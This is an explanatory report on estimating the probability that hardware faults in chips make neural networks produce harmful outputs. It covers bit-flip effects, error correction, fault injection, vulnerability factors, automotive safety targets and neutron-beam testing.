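# Estimating the probability that a hardware fault makes a neural network produce a harmful output: occurrence, exposure and severity

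## Hardware faults and how neural networks run on chips

A hardware fault is a physical malfunction in a chip, such as a stored bit that flips from 0 to 1 or a wire stuck at one value. Neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, can perform trillions of arithmetic operations to produce one answer, and a fault can corrupt any of them. Most of these corruptions don't change the answer. Some do, and a few of those changes are harmful, such as when a self-driving car's vision system mistakes a truck for a bird. Engineers estimate the probability of a harmful output by splitting it into factors that they can measure or simulate separately.

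This report covers accidental faults during inference, when a trained network answers queries. Much of the recent evidence on defective chips comes from training, because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once and one bad chip can spoil a lot of work. Inference uses the same kind of chips, so this evidence is a good guide to what breaks, though it is less useful for predicting how a fault affects an answer.

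### Transient and permanent faults

A transient fault corrupts a value once and leaves the circuit undamaged. The classic cause is a high-energy particle that hits the silicon and disturbs the charge holding a bit. *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications* (Li, Hari and colleagues, 2025) uses the common name for the result, a soft error. When the chip writes a new value to the same place, it erases the error there.

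Low voltage can also cause faults. Logic gates switch more slowly when the supply voltage drops, but the clock that tells the circuit when to store a result does not slow down. If the voltage falls far enough, the clock ticks before the signal has arrived and the circuit stores a wrong bit (a "timing violation"). *Faults That Fortify* (2026), a study of graphics processing units (GPUs) running below their nominal voltage, reports that timing violations become exponentially more likely as the voltage margin shrinks. Low voltage flips bits in on-chip memory too, because the memory cells tolerate less electrical noise (Xie, Wan and colleagues, *CREATE*, 2026).

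Some designers lower the voltage on purpose to save energy. *CREATE* studies chips run this way, as does *DRIFT* (2026), which studies image generators. Brief, unintended dips, called voltage droops, also occur. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes AI workloads whose power draw jumps in less than a millisecond, sometimes faster than the voltage regulators can respond, making the voltage at the GPU core undershoot and overshoot.

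A permanent fault stays in the circuit and can affect every later computation. Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, attribute permanent faults to manufacturing defects that testing misses, weak structures that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. In the simplest case, a point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1 under all conditions. In other cases, a transistor or wire has partly degraded, so its signal arrives late and errors appear only at certain voltages or clock frequencies. These faults are intermittent, meaning that the errors come and go although the damage is permanent. Dimitris Gizopoulos, a computer architect writing in the blog Computer Architecture Today, adds ordinary timing variation between chips as another root cause.

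Some hardware faults appear to develop as chips age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the company's confirmed cases. Another 25% surfaced within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment. The sample is small, and a defect found late may have been present from the start but undetected until the chip processed data that triggered it. However, an affected GPU's error rate typically rose after errors began, which suggests ageing. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) likewise reports that a device may fail its computational checks only after months of use.

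### What a flipped bit does to a number

Networks mostly compute with floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. The common 16-bit format, FP16, has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. If the sign bit is $s$, the exponent bits read as a whole number are $E$, and the mantissa bits read as a whole number are $M$, the stored value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{M}{1024}\right).$$

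(The lowest and highest values of $E$ are special: they encode zero and very small numbers at one end, infinity and "not a number" at the other.) The number 0.5 has $s = 0$, $E = 14$ and $M = 0$. The damage from one flip depends almost entirely on where the flip lands:

| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50049 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
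| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 for every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, so flipping it makes a small number enormous. The reverse flip is milder. For example, it turns 2 into 0, an error of only 2. Li and colleagues saw the same asymmetry when they corrupted bits in running image classifiers. Flips in the high exponent bits caused most of the damage, and flips from 0 to 1 caused more than flips from 1 to 0.

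The number format determines how much a single bit flip can change a stored value. In the 32-bit format, which has eight exponent bits, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. In an 8-bit integer, no single flip can change the stored value by more than 128 steps. Li and colleagues report that in an image classifier called NiN, 1.62% of injected faults reached the output in the 32-bit format and 0.28% in FP16. A result for one format therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, including the smaller formats on newer chips, such as the 4-bit floating-point numbers that NVIDIA offers for inference on its Blackwell Ultra GPUs.

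A single flipped bit is a reasonable model of a particle strike on a memory cell, but a poor model of a permanent fault in logic. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent faults in a data-centre GPU and found that about half of the corrupted values had become zero. Among the remaining ordinary bit-flip corruptions, fewer than 40% involved only one bit.

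### How an accelerator computes a layer

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers (activations), multiplies them by numbers fixed during training (weights), and adds up the products. For a batch of inputs, this amounts to multiplying two large matrices, with dimensions in the thousands for an image classifier such as ResNet-50. *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022) describes the typical chip for this work, an accelerator, which cuts the matrices into small blocks and distributes them to many arrays of multiply-accumulate units. Each unit multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. Data flow from a large main memory through successively smaller caches to tiny ones beside each array, where the array can reuse a block without fetching it again. A transient fault in one of those tiny caches can affect only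 the few products that use the corrupted block, whereas a permanent fault there can affect every block that passes through.

Large memories usually have an error-correcting code (ECC). The memory stores extra check bits with each word of data, and each check bit records whether some subset of the data bits holds an odd or even number of ones. The subsets overlap so that flipping any single bit causes a different combination of checks to fail. The hardware uses that combination to find the wrong bit and flip it back. The usual code corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two.

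This protection takes up relatively little area on a large cache. On the small caches beside the arrays, which may number in the thousands, it greatly reduces performance, according to Omland and colleagues. Designers can leave it out there partly because neural networks tolerate errors better than most programs do. But the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has error correction on its main memory, its shared cache, and the small caches and registers next to the arithmetic units, according to NVIDIA's description of the chip.

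Arithmetic logic is harder to protect than memory. A code can check that data read from memory match what was written, but a multiplier's output is supposed to differ from its inputs, so the general check is to repeat the computation and compare the results. According to Tung and colleagues, this takes twice the work to detect an error and three times the work to correct it. Most chips therefore have gaps in their protection. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* notes that accelerators combine ECC on memory with simpler checks on network links and still leave some hardware blocks uncovered. At ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between a GPU's count of ECC errors and its wrong results, as one would expect if the faults are in the arithmetic logic.

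### Outcomes, failure rates and fault injection

A fault can have four outcomes. If its effect disappears before reaching the output, the fault is masked. If ECC repairs the data before the network uses it, the fault is a corrected error. If the hardware or software detects a problem it cannot repair, or the program crashes or hangs, the result is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). If the program produces a wrong result with no error signal, the result is silent data corruption (SDC).

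*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. When one bit in a word of GPU memory flips, ECC corrects it and the system does not log the event. When two bits flip, the GPU tries to swap the faulty memory row for a spare. Two of Delta's three GPU models, the A100 and the H100, can also terminate the program that was using the bad address, so the user gets a failed job instead of a wrong answer that looks right.

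Studies draw the boundaries between these classes differently. Zheng and colleagues list crashes separately from DUEs, while many others count them together. The definition of SDC varies more. Tung and colleagues count any difference in the output memory. In their main results, Li and colleagues count a changed top label, so they would treat a run as harmless if every class score moved slightly but the ranking held. Two SDC rates can therefore differ widely on identical hardware. Research has also focused more on silent cases than on crashes and hangs, which Ahmadilivani and colleagues found understudied in a review of 139 papers, summarised in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026). A hang in a car's vision system is also dangerous, although the car can detect it.

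Engineers state failure rates in FIT, short for failures in time. One FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. According to Li and colleagues, the strictest class of the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires the whole chip that runs the network to stay below 10 FIT from soft errors. At 10 FIT, one chip would fail about once every 11,400 years. Rates add up across chips, so 10,000 such chips would produce a failure roughly every 14 months. Any FIT figure depends on what counts as a failure, since raw bit flips are far more common than wrong labels. FIT also suits particle strikes better than defects, because strikes arrive at a fairly steady rate. Gizopoulos argues in Computer Architecture Today that knowing what share of chips is defective is not enough to work out how often those chips produce wrong results.

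Waiting for natural faults usually takes too long, so researchers cause them deliberately, a method called fault injection. They run the network once normally, then run it again on the same input, corrupt one value during the run, and compare the two outputs. Repeating this thousands of times with different corruptions gives the fraction of faults that lead to each outcome. Li and colleagues, for example, injected 3,000 random faults into each hardware component they studied, one fault per run. Researchers can corrupt the value in a detailed simulation of the circuit, in a program that imitates the accelerator, or in software on a real chip. In every case the result depends on the fault model, which is the assumption about what a fault does to the data.

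### One flipped bit, from cache to label

Omland and colleagues use a small example to show how a fault spreads. An accelerator multiplies two 16×16 matrices, cut into 4×4 blocks, and each of four arrays computes one quarter of the result. Suppose the right-hand matrix holds weights. An array loads a block of weights into its small cache and uses it twice, for two blocks of the output. If a bit flips before the first use, both output blocks are wrong. If it flips between the two uses, only the second is wrong. If it flips after the second use, the array never reads the bad value, so the fault is masked.

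In the worst of these cases, suppose the flipped bit is the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.5, which becomes 32,768. In the matrix multiplication, this weight enters four sums in each of the two output blocks, so the error can affect eight of the 256 outputs. Each sum multiplies the weight by an activation. If the activation is 0, the product is still 0 and the output doesn't change. If the activation is 0.1, the product is about 3,277 instead of 0.05. Had the flip hit the lowest mantissa bit instead, that product would have been off by about 0.00005. FP16 numbers near 3 are about 0.002 apart, so rounding a sum of that size would usually have removed the error.

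The wrong sums then pass through the rest of the network. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. If the weight had been −0.5, the flip would have pushed the sums far below zero, and ReLU would have set them to 0. A large positive value passes through ReLU unchanged, and the next layer adds it into many more sums. Some networks rescale activations between layers, which shrinks such outliers. In the classifiers AlexNet and CaffeNet, Li and colleagues found that faults in early layers changed the label less often than faults in late ones, which they attribute to this rescaling.

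The classifier ends with one score for each class (1,000 of them in the standard ImageNet test) and reports the class with the highest score. The disturbance changes the label only if it gives another class the highest score. For AlexNet in FP16, Li and colleagues estimated the probability that a fault changes the label at about 0.3%. When a fault did change the label in the ImageNet classifiers, the new label was usually one that the fault-free run had not ranked in its top five.

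The probability of the whole sequence is the product of three probabilities. The occurrence term is the probability that such a fault happens in the hardware while the network is using it. The exposure term is the probability that the fault, if it happens, changes the output. The severity term is the probability that a changed output is seriously wrong by a stated criterion.

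## How the failure probability is split into three terms

Multiplying the three terms works because of the chain rule of probability, which holds for any events at all. Write $f$ for a kind of fault, such as a bit flip in a small cache, $C$ for the event that the output changes, and $H$ for the event that the output is harmful. The probability that all three occur in one run of the network is

$$P(f, C, H) = P(f) \times P(C \mid f) \times P(H \mid C, f),$$

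where the bar means "given". The rule is just the definition of conditional probability applied twice. $P(C \mid f)$ is $P(f, C)$ divided by $P(f)$, and $P(H \mid C, f)$ is $P(f, C, H)$ divided by $P(f, C)$. Multiply the factors together and everything cancels except $P(f, C, H)$. Adding up the fault kinds gives the total:

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_f P(f) \times P(\text{output changes} \mid f) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{output changes}, f).$$

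The sum counts a harmful output only if the fault changed that output. It also assumes that each run contains at most one fault, so the kinds of fault are mutually exclusive. This assumption is nearly exact for particle strikes. If the chance of one strike during a run is one in a billion, the chance of two is around one in a billion billion. But a chip at very low voltage can make many errors in one run. The formula still works there, but $f$ has to stand for a whole pattern of errors, such as "one in every million bits flips".

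### Conditioning, not independence

The derivation holds even if the three terms are not independent, provided the severity term is estimated from faults that changed the output, with each kind of fault represented in proportion to the number of output changes it caused.

Suppose that half of all faults are flips in exponent bits and half are flips in mantissa bits. (The numbers here are invented.) An exponent flip changes the output with probability 0.5, and the changed output is then harmful with probability 0.8. For a mantissa flip the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.02. Out of 1,000 faults:

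| | Exponent flips | Mantissa flips | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Changed outputs | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Harmful outputs | 200 | 3 | 203 |

The harm rate is therefore 0.203. An engineer who averages each term separately gets an exposure of 0.4 and a severity of 0.41, whose product is 0.164, about a fifth too low. The exposure average is correct, but the severity average gives mantissa flips half the weight even though they cause only 150 of the 400 changed outputs. The correct pooled severity is 203/400, or 0.5075, and multiplying it by 0.4 gives 0.203.

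The gap of 0.039 is the covariance between exposure and severity across the fault kinds. It is positive because the faults that change the output more often also do more damage when they change it. Swapping the two exposure values, so that exponent flips change the output with probability 0.3 and mantissa flips with probability 0.5, lowers the true harm rate to 0.125. The product of the averages is still 0.164, so it now overestimates the true rate.

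The harm rate also depends on how common each kind of fault is. If faults hit every exponent and mantissa bit of an FP16 number equally often, ten out of fifteen would be mantissa flips, and the harm rate in the original example would fall from 0.203 to 0.137, even though the network and its response to each fault would be unchanged. A harm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of faults and the inputs used. If exposure is measured on one set of images and severity on another, their product may not describe either set.

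Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a glossary for users of the company's safety-analysis software, defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the product of their unconditional probabilities. Analysts can easily overlook this dependence in fault trees, which are diagrams that combine component failures with AND and OR. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) warns that people who draw two events separately tend to believe the events are independent, even where an objective look would find a correlation.

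### Harm relative to the fault-free output

Neural networks make mistakes even on hardware that works correctly. If a car's vision system calls a truck a van both with and without the fault, the fault did not cause the mistake. Fault injection therefore needs a fault-free run as its reference. Likhopoy, Park and colleagues call this the "golden run" in *Functional Safety Workflow of Internal IP (NPU) Within Large Automotive IC*, which tests a neural-network processor for cars.

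For a classifier, the choice of comparison can change the result a great deal. Imagine 1,000 test images, of which the sound network labels 760 correctly. With one fault injected per image, 10 correct labels become wrong, 2 wrong labels become correct, and 5 wrong labels become different wrong labels. These are some of the figures an engineer could report:

- 24.8% of the outputs are wrong, mostly through no fault of the hardware.
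- 1.7% of the labels changed.
- 1.0% of the labels went from correct to wrong.
- Accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

Only the middle two are probabilities of something the fault did. The accuracy figure is a net change, because it subtracts the wrong answers the fault happened to correct from the correct answers it spoiled. *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* uses this net change as its failure probability, so its figures of around one percentage point could understate how often a fault spoils a correct answer. It is also unclear how to treat the five images that went from one wrong label to another. If the fault-free network labels a truck as a van and the faulty one labels it as a bird, the fault has probably made the error worse, so the severity criterion should compare the two outputs with each other as well as with the correct label.

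Many chatbots pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently even on fault-free hardware. The runs with and without the fault need the same random choices, or the comparison will count ordinary variation as an effect of the fault.

### The two-factor version

Omland and colleagues, who work mostly at Intel, start from risk instead of probability. For a program $p$ and a fault $f$, they define

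$$\text{risk} = \Pr(f, \text{severity} \mid p) \times \text{severity}.$$

Severity here is a level on a scale where 0 means no failure and higher numbers mean worse failures. The probability is the chance that the fault occurs and causes a failure of that level. Under this definition of risk, a one-in-a-billion chance of a level-3 failure carries the same risk as a three-in-a-billion chance of a level-1 failure. This makes sense only if a level-3 failure is three times as bad as a level-1 failure.

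They then split the probability into two factors:

$$\Pr(f, \text{severity} \mid p) = \underbrace{\Pr(f \mid p)}_{\text{exposure}} \times \underbrace{\Pr(\text{severity} \mid f, p)}_{\text{conditional failure}}.$$

Studies use the word "exposure" in different senses, which can mislead anyone comparing them. Omland and colleagues use "exposure probability" for the chance that the fault occurs while the program is exposed to it. In their example, a program that never uses floating-point numbers has an exposure probability of zero for a fault in the floating-point unit, however faulty the unit is. In the three-term version, this probability is part of the occurrence term.

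Their "conditional failure probability" combines the other two terms, exposure and severity. Their example is a program whose output is a single 32-bit floating-point number and a fault that only ever flips the last bit. The relative error is $2^{-23}$, about one part in eight million, which would not count as a failure for most programs, so the conditional failure probability is zero. The three-term version gives the same product but also shows that exposure is 1, because the fault always changes the output, and severity is 0, because the change never matters. A fault that the network masks completely would also have a conditional failure probability of zero, but because its exposure is 0, that probability would stay at zero under a stricter definition of failure.

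The main practical argument for a separate severity term is that an engineer who keeps the changed outputs can score them again under a new criterion without injecting new faults. This is useful because people disagree about which changes matter, even though checking whether an output changed is a mechanical comparison. The severity term may add little for a classifier that only reports a label, but for a program that writes essays, most of the disagreement is likely to be about severity.

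Omland and colleagues say that calculating the risk is trivial once they have the failure probability, and they then concentrate on that probability. The multiplication is trivial, but assigning the severity numbers may not be.

### The older chain of vulnerability factors

Processor designers multiplied probabilities like these long before neural networks became a common workload. They introduced the architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) in 2003 because the raw rate of particle strikes overstates the number of failures. Many strikes hit bits that don't affect the program's result. For example, a strike on the branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which instruction comes next, can cause a wrong guess that slows the program but doesn't change its output.

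The AVF of a hardware structure is the probability that a fault in it affects the program. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos, in *Demystifying the System Vulnerability Stack* (2021), give the usual formula:

$$\text{FIT of a structure} = \text{AVF} \times \text{FIT per bit} \times \text{number of bits}.$$

The processor's failure rate is the sum of the failure rates of its structures. Suppose a 32-kilobyte cache (262,144 bits) has a raw rate of 0.001 FIT per bit and an AVF of 5%. The raw rate for the whole cache is 262 FIT, but it contributes 13 FIT to the processor's failure rate.

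An AVF combines hardware and software effects. The hardware can mask a fault when, for example, a processor starts an instruction on a guess, uses a corrupted register, and then discards the result because the guess was wrong. If the corrupted value reaches the program, the software can still mask the fault by overwriting the value or never using it. Sridharan and Kaeli proposed measuring these effects separately, with a hardware vulnerability factor (HVF) for the chance that a fault becomes visible to the software and a program vulnerability factor (PVF) for the chance that a visible fault affects the result.

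Omland and colleagues write the resulting chain as

$$\text{failure rate} \approx \sum_u F_u \sum_c R_c \times \text{TVF}_{u,c} \times \text{HVF}_{u,c} \times \text{PVF}_{u,c}.$$

Here $u$ is a condition of use, $F_u$ is the fraction of time the program spends in it, $c$ is a circuit, and $R_c$ is that circuit's raw fault rate. The timing vulnerability factor (TVF) accounts for strikes that come at a harmless moment. For example, a storage element that spends half its time taking in new data, which would overwrite any error, has a TVF of about 0.5. The subscripts, like the conditioning bars in the chain rule, show that all the factors must come from the same circuit and condition. PVF also depends on the program.

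Omland and colleagues doubt that the chain saves much work for neural networks. With many ordinary programs, an engineer can set PVF to 1 and get a rough estimate without studying the program. A neural network's PVF is far below 1, and they want to measure that resilience. An engineer would have to estimate a separate PVF for every network, circuit and condition of use, so simulating the whole path from the fault to the output may be easier.

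Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos object, more basically, that the layers can't be measured separately in the way the chain suggests. They injected faults into simulated Arm processors running ten small programs. In qsort, which sorts data, more than 70% of the faults that got past the hardware layer appeared as wrong data. In sha, which computes a kind of digital fingerprint, fewer than 12% did. Other faults made the processor execute the wrong instruction or read the wrong operand. Software-level studies typically inject only wrong data, so they estimate PVF for a mix of faults that the hardware may not produce, which is another form of the averaging mistake in the two-fault example.

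Some faults also skip the program layer. If a bit flips in a finished result waiting in a cache, a peripheral device may read the corrupted result directly from the cache. The output is then wrong, but no PVF can account for the error because the corrupted value never passed through the program. Such cases made up 29% of the faults leaving the hardware layer on average, and as many as 62% in some configurations. Software-only estimates ranked 13 of the 45 pairs of programs in the opposite order from the full simulation.

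In principle, conditioning on how the fault appears to the software should fix this. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos tried it by weighting PVF by the measured mix of ways faults appeared, leaving out faults that bypass the program. However, the refined figures barely differed between processors for which the full simulation found clearly different vulnerabilities. Perhaps the categories were too coarse, since "wrong data" covers both a tiny rounding error and a huge number. None of the ten programs was a neural network, so the estimation errors may differ in size on accelerators, but they should have the same cause.

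An AVF also does not measure severity. It usually counts any wrong output and any crash, so comparing it with a harm rate requires separating out the crashes and then judging which wrong outputs are harmful.

### What the car-safety standard means by exposure and severity

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, uses the same words for things outside the network. Its unit of analysis is a hazardous event, meaning a malfunction combined with a driving situation. The consultancy Kugler Maag gives the example of headlights going out on a dark, winding country road. Engineers rate each event on three scales:

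- severity, the extent of the injuries, from S0 to S3
- exposure, how often the driving situation arises, from E0 to E4
- controllability, whether the driver or other people can avert the injury

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) combines the ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most stringent.

None of these ratings depends on how often a chip fails. Van Eikema Hommes (2012) counts this as a strength in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, a US Department of Transportation review. The older industrial standard IEC 61508 used component failure rates to set its safety levels, whereas under ISO 26262 engineers first rate how dangerous a malfunction would be and then determine how rare it has to be.

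The failure rate enters through a separate target, the "probabilistic metric for hardware failure". Despite its name, it is an hourly rate: the estimated rate at which random hardware failures cause the hazard. In Compliance lists the targets:

| Safety level | Target | Status |
|---|---|---|
| D | Under 10 FIT | Required |
| C | Under 100 FIT | Required |
| B | Under 100 FIT | Recommended |
| A | None | – |

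The 10 FIT target applies to the hazard, so it covers the combined failures of the chip running the network, the sensors, the power supply and everything else that could cause the same hazard. A component can have a raw failure rate above 10 FIT if something detects its failures. In Compliance gives the example of an electric power-steering system in which one driver chip has a dangerous failure rate of 28 FIT, nearly three times the limit for level D. A check on the motor current detects an estimated 90% of these failures, which leaves 2.8 FIT, plus a small amount for cases where the check itself has broken.

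The standard also sets a minimum share of single faults that must be harmless or covered by a protection: 90% for level B, 97% for C and 99% for D. The neural-network processor that Likhopoy and colleagues tested had to reach level B. They planned for 96% coverage in its two largest processing blocks but only 60% in the controller, and weighted each of the six blocks by its share of the failure rate. The weighted average was about 91.4%, which meets the 90% target. A simple average of the six figures would have been 83.7%, below the target. The weights matter for the same reason as in the two-fault example, but here the simple average errs on the cautious side.

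In a car, whether a harmful output injures anyone also depends on the driving situation and the driver's reaction. A vision system that mistakes a truck for a bird has produced a harmful output by most criteria, but nobody gets hurt unless the truck is in the car's path and the driver fails to brake. An estimate of injuries would therefore need factors beyond the three terms, and these should not count the same thing twice. If the severity criterion already ignores mistakes about distant trucks, for instance, discounting again for how often trucks are close would make the system look safer than it is.

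Some of the ratings are based on little data. In 2012 van Eikema Hommes called the exposure estimate potentially subjective and suggested considering severity alone when setting the safety level. *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* (van Eikema Hommes, 2016) repeats the suggestion for software and for cases where nobody has a statistically valid failure probability. Using severity alone avoids multiplying by a guess, but it treats a weekly failure the same as a once-a-century failure of equal severity. For random hardware faults, where engineers can estimate a rate, this discards a lot of information.

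The vocabularies line up as follows:

| Vocabulary | Occurrence term | Exposure term | Severity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omland and colleagues | "Exposure probability" | Part of "conditional failure probability" | The rest of "conditional failure probability" |
| Vulnerability-factor chain | Raw fault rate and time in each condition of use | Timing, hardware and program factors | None; any wrong output or crash counts |
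| ISO 26262 ratings | None | None; "exposure" is how often a driving situation arises | None; "severity" is the extent of injury |
| ISO 26262 failure-rate target | Included in the hazard rate | Included in the hazard rate | Included, with the hazard as the criterion |

The boundary between occurrence and exposure is partly a convention. For example, some engineers include the timing factor in the raw fault rate, which makes it part of occurrence instead of exposure. The product is the same either way, as long as the factor is applied only once.

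### Probability per inference, rate per hour and expected count

The chain rule gives a probability for one run of the network. The car standard sets a rate per hour, and a company running thousands of chips may care most about the expected number of harmful outputs. Converting between these three measures is easy when faults are brief and rare.

Take transient faults in the small caches beside an accelerator's arrays. Omland and colleagues estimate the probability of such a fault during one inference as

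$$\Pr(f \mid p) \approx 1 - \exp(-N \tau R),$$

where $N$ is the number of small block multiplications in the inference, $\tau$ is the time that each one takes, and $R$ is the fault rate of one cache. Only the total cache time matters, so four arrays working for one second give the same result as one array working for four. When $N \tau R$ is tiny, the whole expression is practically equal to it.

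Suppose an inference keeps 3,600 caches busy for 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 cache-hours in total. If each cache has a fault rate of 1 FIT, the probability of a fault during the inference is $10^{-11}$. With a harm rate of 0.002, the probability of a harmful output is $2 \times 10^{-14}$ per inference. A chip that runs continuously completes 360,000 such inferences an hour, so the hourly rate of harmful outputs is $7.2 \times 10^{-9}$, or 7.2 FIT. If the chip is idle half the time, the hourly rate falls to 3.6 FIT, but the probability per inference stays the same.

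Multiplying the failure rate by the hours of use gives the probability of a failure over a lifetime. *In Compliance* takes 9,500 hours as a typical working life for a car. At 10 FIT, a car has about a 1 in 10,500 chance of a hazardous hardware failure during its life, and a million such cars would have about 95 failures in total.

These conversions treat each fault as causing at most one harmful output. A permanent fault can cause far more, as can a transient flip in a stored weight, which affects every inference until the chip reloads the weight. Suppose a neural network that processes camera images runs 30 times a second, a fault goes unnoticed for ten hours, and each inference during the fault has a 1% chance of being harmful because of it. The expected number of harmful outputs is 30 × 36,000 × 0.01, or 10,800, but these may count as only one failure in a FIT rate. Faults in a data centre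 may go unnoticed for longer than ten hours, since many of ByteDance's defective GPUs were found only around a year after deployment.

Lasting faults also make harmful outputs cluster. Suppose two fleets each have 1,000 chips, and each chip gives a million answers a day. In the first fleet, every answer has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being harmful because of a transient fault. In the second, 999 chips are perfect and one is defective, and one in every thousand of the defective chip's answers is harmful. Both fleets average 1,000 harmful answers a day, or one in a million. But the chance that a randomly chosen chip produces at least one harmful answer that day is 63% in the first fleet and only 0.1% in the second.

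The expected number of harmful outputs is the same for both fleets because expected counts add up whether or not the events are independent. The probability of at least one harmful output does depend on whether they are independent. If p is the average probability that an answer is harmful and n is the number of answers, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would give 63% for both fleets, which is badly wrong for the one with the defective chip. Which number to use depends on the purpose. For a car, the chance of at least one harmful output matters most, because a single one can cause a crash. For a company deciding whether to search for bad chips, the clustering helps, because removing one chip would solve the whole problem.

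Permanent faults also make the occurrence term harder to estimate, since a defect matters only when the network uses the defective part. Omland and colleagues consider a program that makes ten matrix multiplications, each on four arrays, on a chip with one defective array. With 16 arrays to choose from, there are 43,680 ways to assign the work for each multiplication and about $10^{46}$ for the whole program. They suggest bounding the probability that the program uses the defective array instead. Suppose the chip chooses arrays at random for each multiplication. In the worst case, it always chooses from the same 16 arrays, including the defective one, and the program uses the defective array at least once with a probability of about 94%. In the best case, it chooses from all 512 arrays, and the probability is about 7.5%. Over 1,000 runs, the program is almost certain to use the defective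 array in either case, but the expected number of affected runs is about 944 in the worst case and 75 in the best.

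## Measuring how often faults occur

Simulating faults in a network cannot measure how often they occur, because the experimenter decides when they happen. Fernandes dos Santos, Hari and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying GPU Reliability*, point out that such a simulation tracks where a fault goes but doesn't show how likely the fault was. For example, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, corrupted calculations in one in every ten training steps. They describe this as a stress test with far more errors than real clusters report, which they used because at realistic rates they would have waited too long to see anything.

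Engineers have to measure the fault rate on physical chips. They either put a chip in a particle beam and count the errors, or run thousands of chips for months and count the failures. Beam tests measure only transient faults, while the failures that large operators find come mostly from defects.

### Counting errors in a neutron beam

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and about 13 per hour pass through each square centimetre at sea level. Very few disturb a bit, so a test of one chip under natural conditions could take years to produce a single error. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues instead used neutron beams at ChipIR in the UK and LANSCE in the US, which have a mix of energies similar to that of atmospheric neutrons but are around a hundred million times as intense.

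The calculation starts with the number of errors divided by the fluence, which is the number of neutrons per square centimetre that passed through the chip during the test. The result is an area, called the cross-section. It is the size of the target that a neutron would have to hit to cause an error. Multiplying by the natural flux gives a rate:

$$\text{errors per hour} = \frac{\text{errors observed}}{\text{fluence}} \times 13.$$

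In an invented example, a chip makes 100 errors while $10^{11}$ neutrons pass through each square centimetre. Its cross-section is therefore $10^{-9}$ square centimetres, and its natural error rate is $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, or 13 FIT.

What counts as an error depends on the program that the chip runs in the beam. To test a GPU's registers, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues filled them with a known pattern, waited a second, read them back and counted the flipped bits. To test arithmetic, they had each thread do up to 100 million operations of one kind and compared the final result with the known answer. Because they checked only at the end, later operations could hide an earlier error. They estimated by fault injection that at least 70% of errors survived to the check, so the arithmetic rates already include a little masking.

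The beam also has to be weak enough that two strikes rarely occur in the same run. This almost never happens under natural radiation, so results from a test with many double strikes would not scale down properly to natural conditions. The team kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs. Their 1,224 hours of beam time still corresponded to more than 13 million years of natural radiation.

Registers in an older GPU design, Kepler, had roughly ten times the error rate of those in its successor, Volta, which the team attributes to the manufacturing process. On Volta, the circuit that multiplies whole matrices had 12 times the error rate of the next most error-prone arithmetic operation. However, one matrix instruction replaces many ordinary ones, so the team estimates that the matrix multiplications neural networks rely on are about twice as reliable on this circuit as when done in small steps.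 The team published all these rates in arbitrary units to protect commercially sensitive data, so other engineers can use the ratios but can't calculate a FIT rate.

A beam test counts errors but doesn't show which part of the chip the neutron hit. It also provides no information about manufacturing defects or wear. The scaling applies to one level of natural radiation, but the flux rises with altitude. Altenbernd and colleagues note that radiation may matter more if companies build data centres in space, as some have proposed.

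### From one bit to a whole chip

For one bit of cache memory in a 28-nanometre process, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite a rate of $10^{-16}$ to $10^{-15}$ errors per hour, or at most a millionth of a FIT. (The earlier cache example used 0.001 FIT per bit, a round number at least a thousand times higher.) To get a rate for a whole memory, an engineer multiplies by the number of bits in use and by the share of errors that the protection fails to correct:

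$$\lambda = N \times r \times (1 - c),$$

where $N$ is the number of bits holding data that the program needs, $r$ is the rate per bit, and $c$ is the share of errors that the protection corrects.

At the upper figure, a billion bits have a combined rate of $10^{-6}$ errors per hour, or 1,000 FIT. If the network uses only half of them, the rate is 500 FIT. If ECC also corrects every single-bit error, and 2% of strikes flip more than one bit in the same word (the share that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues expect for GPU registers), that leaves 10 FIT. ECC would detect most of these errors but couldn't correct them.

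The team's prediction method assumes that ECC-protected memory contributes no errors. Their beam results suggest this is a reasonable simplification for silent errors, but not for crashes. On the Kepler GPU, silent errors were up to 21 times as frequent with ECC off as with it on. But turning ECC on made detected unrecoverable errors up to five times as frequent, probably because ECC stops a program when it finds damage it cannot repair.

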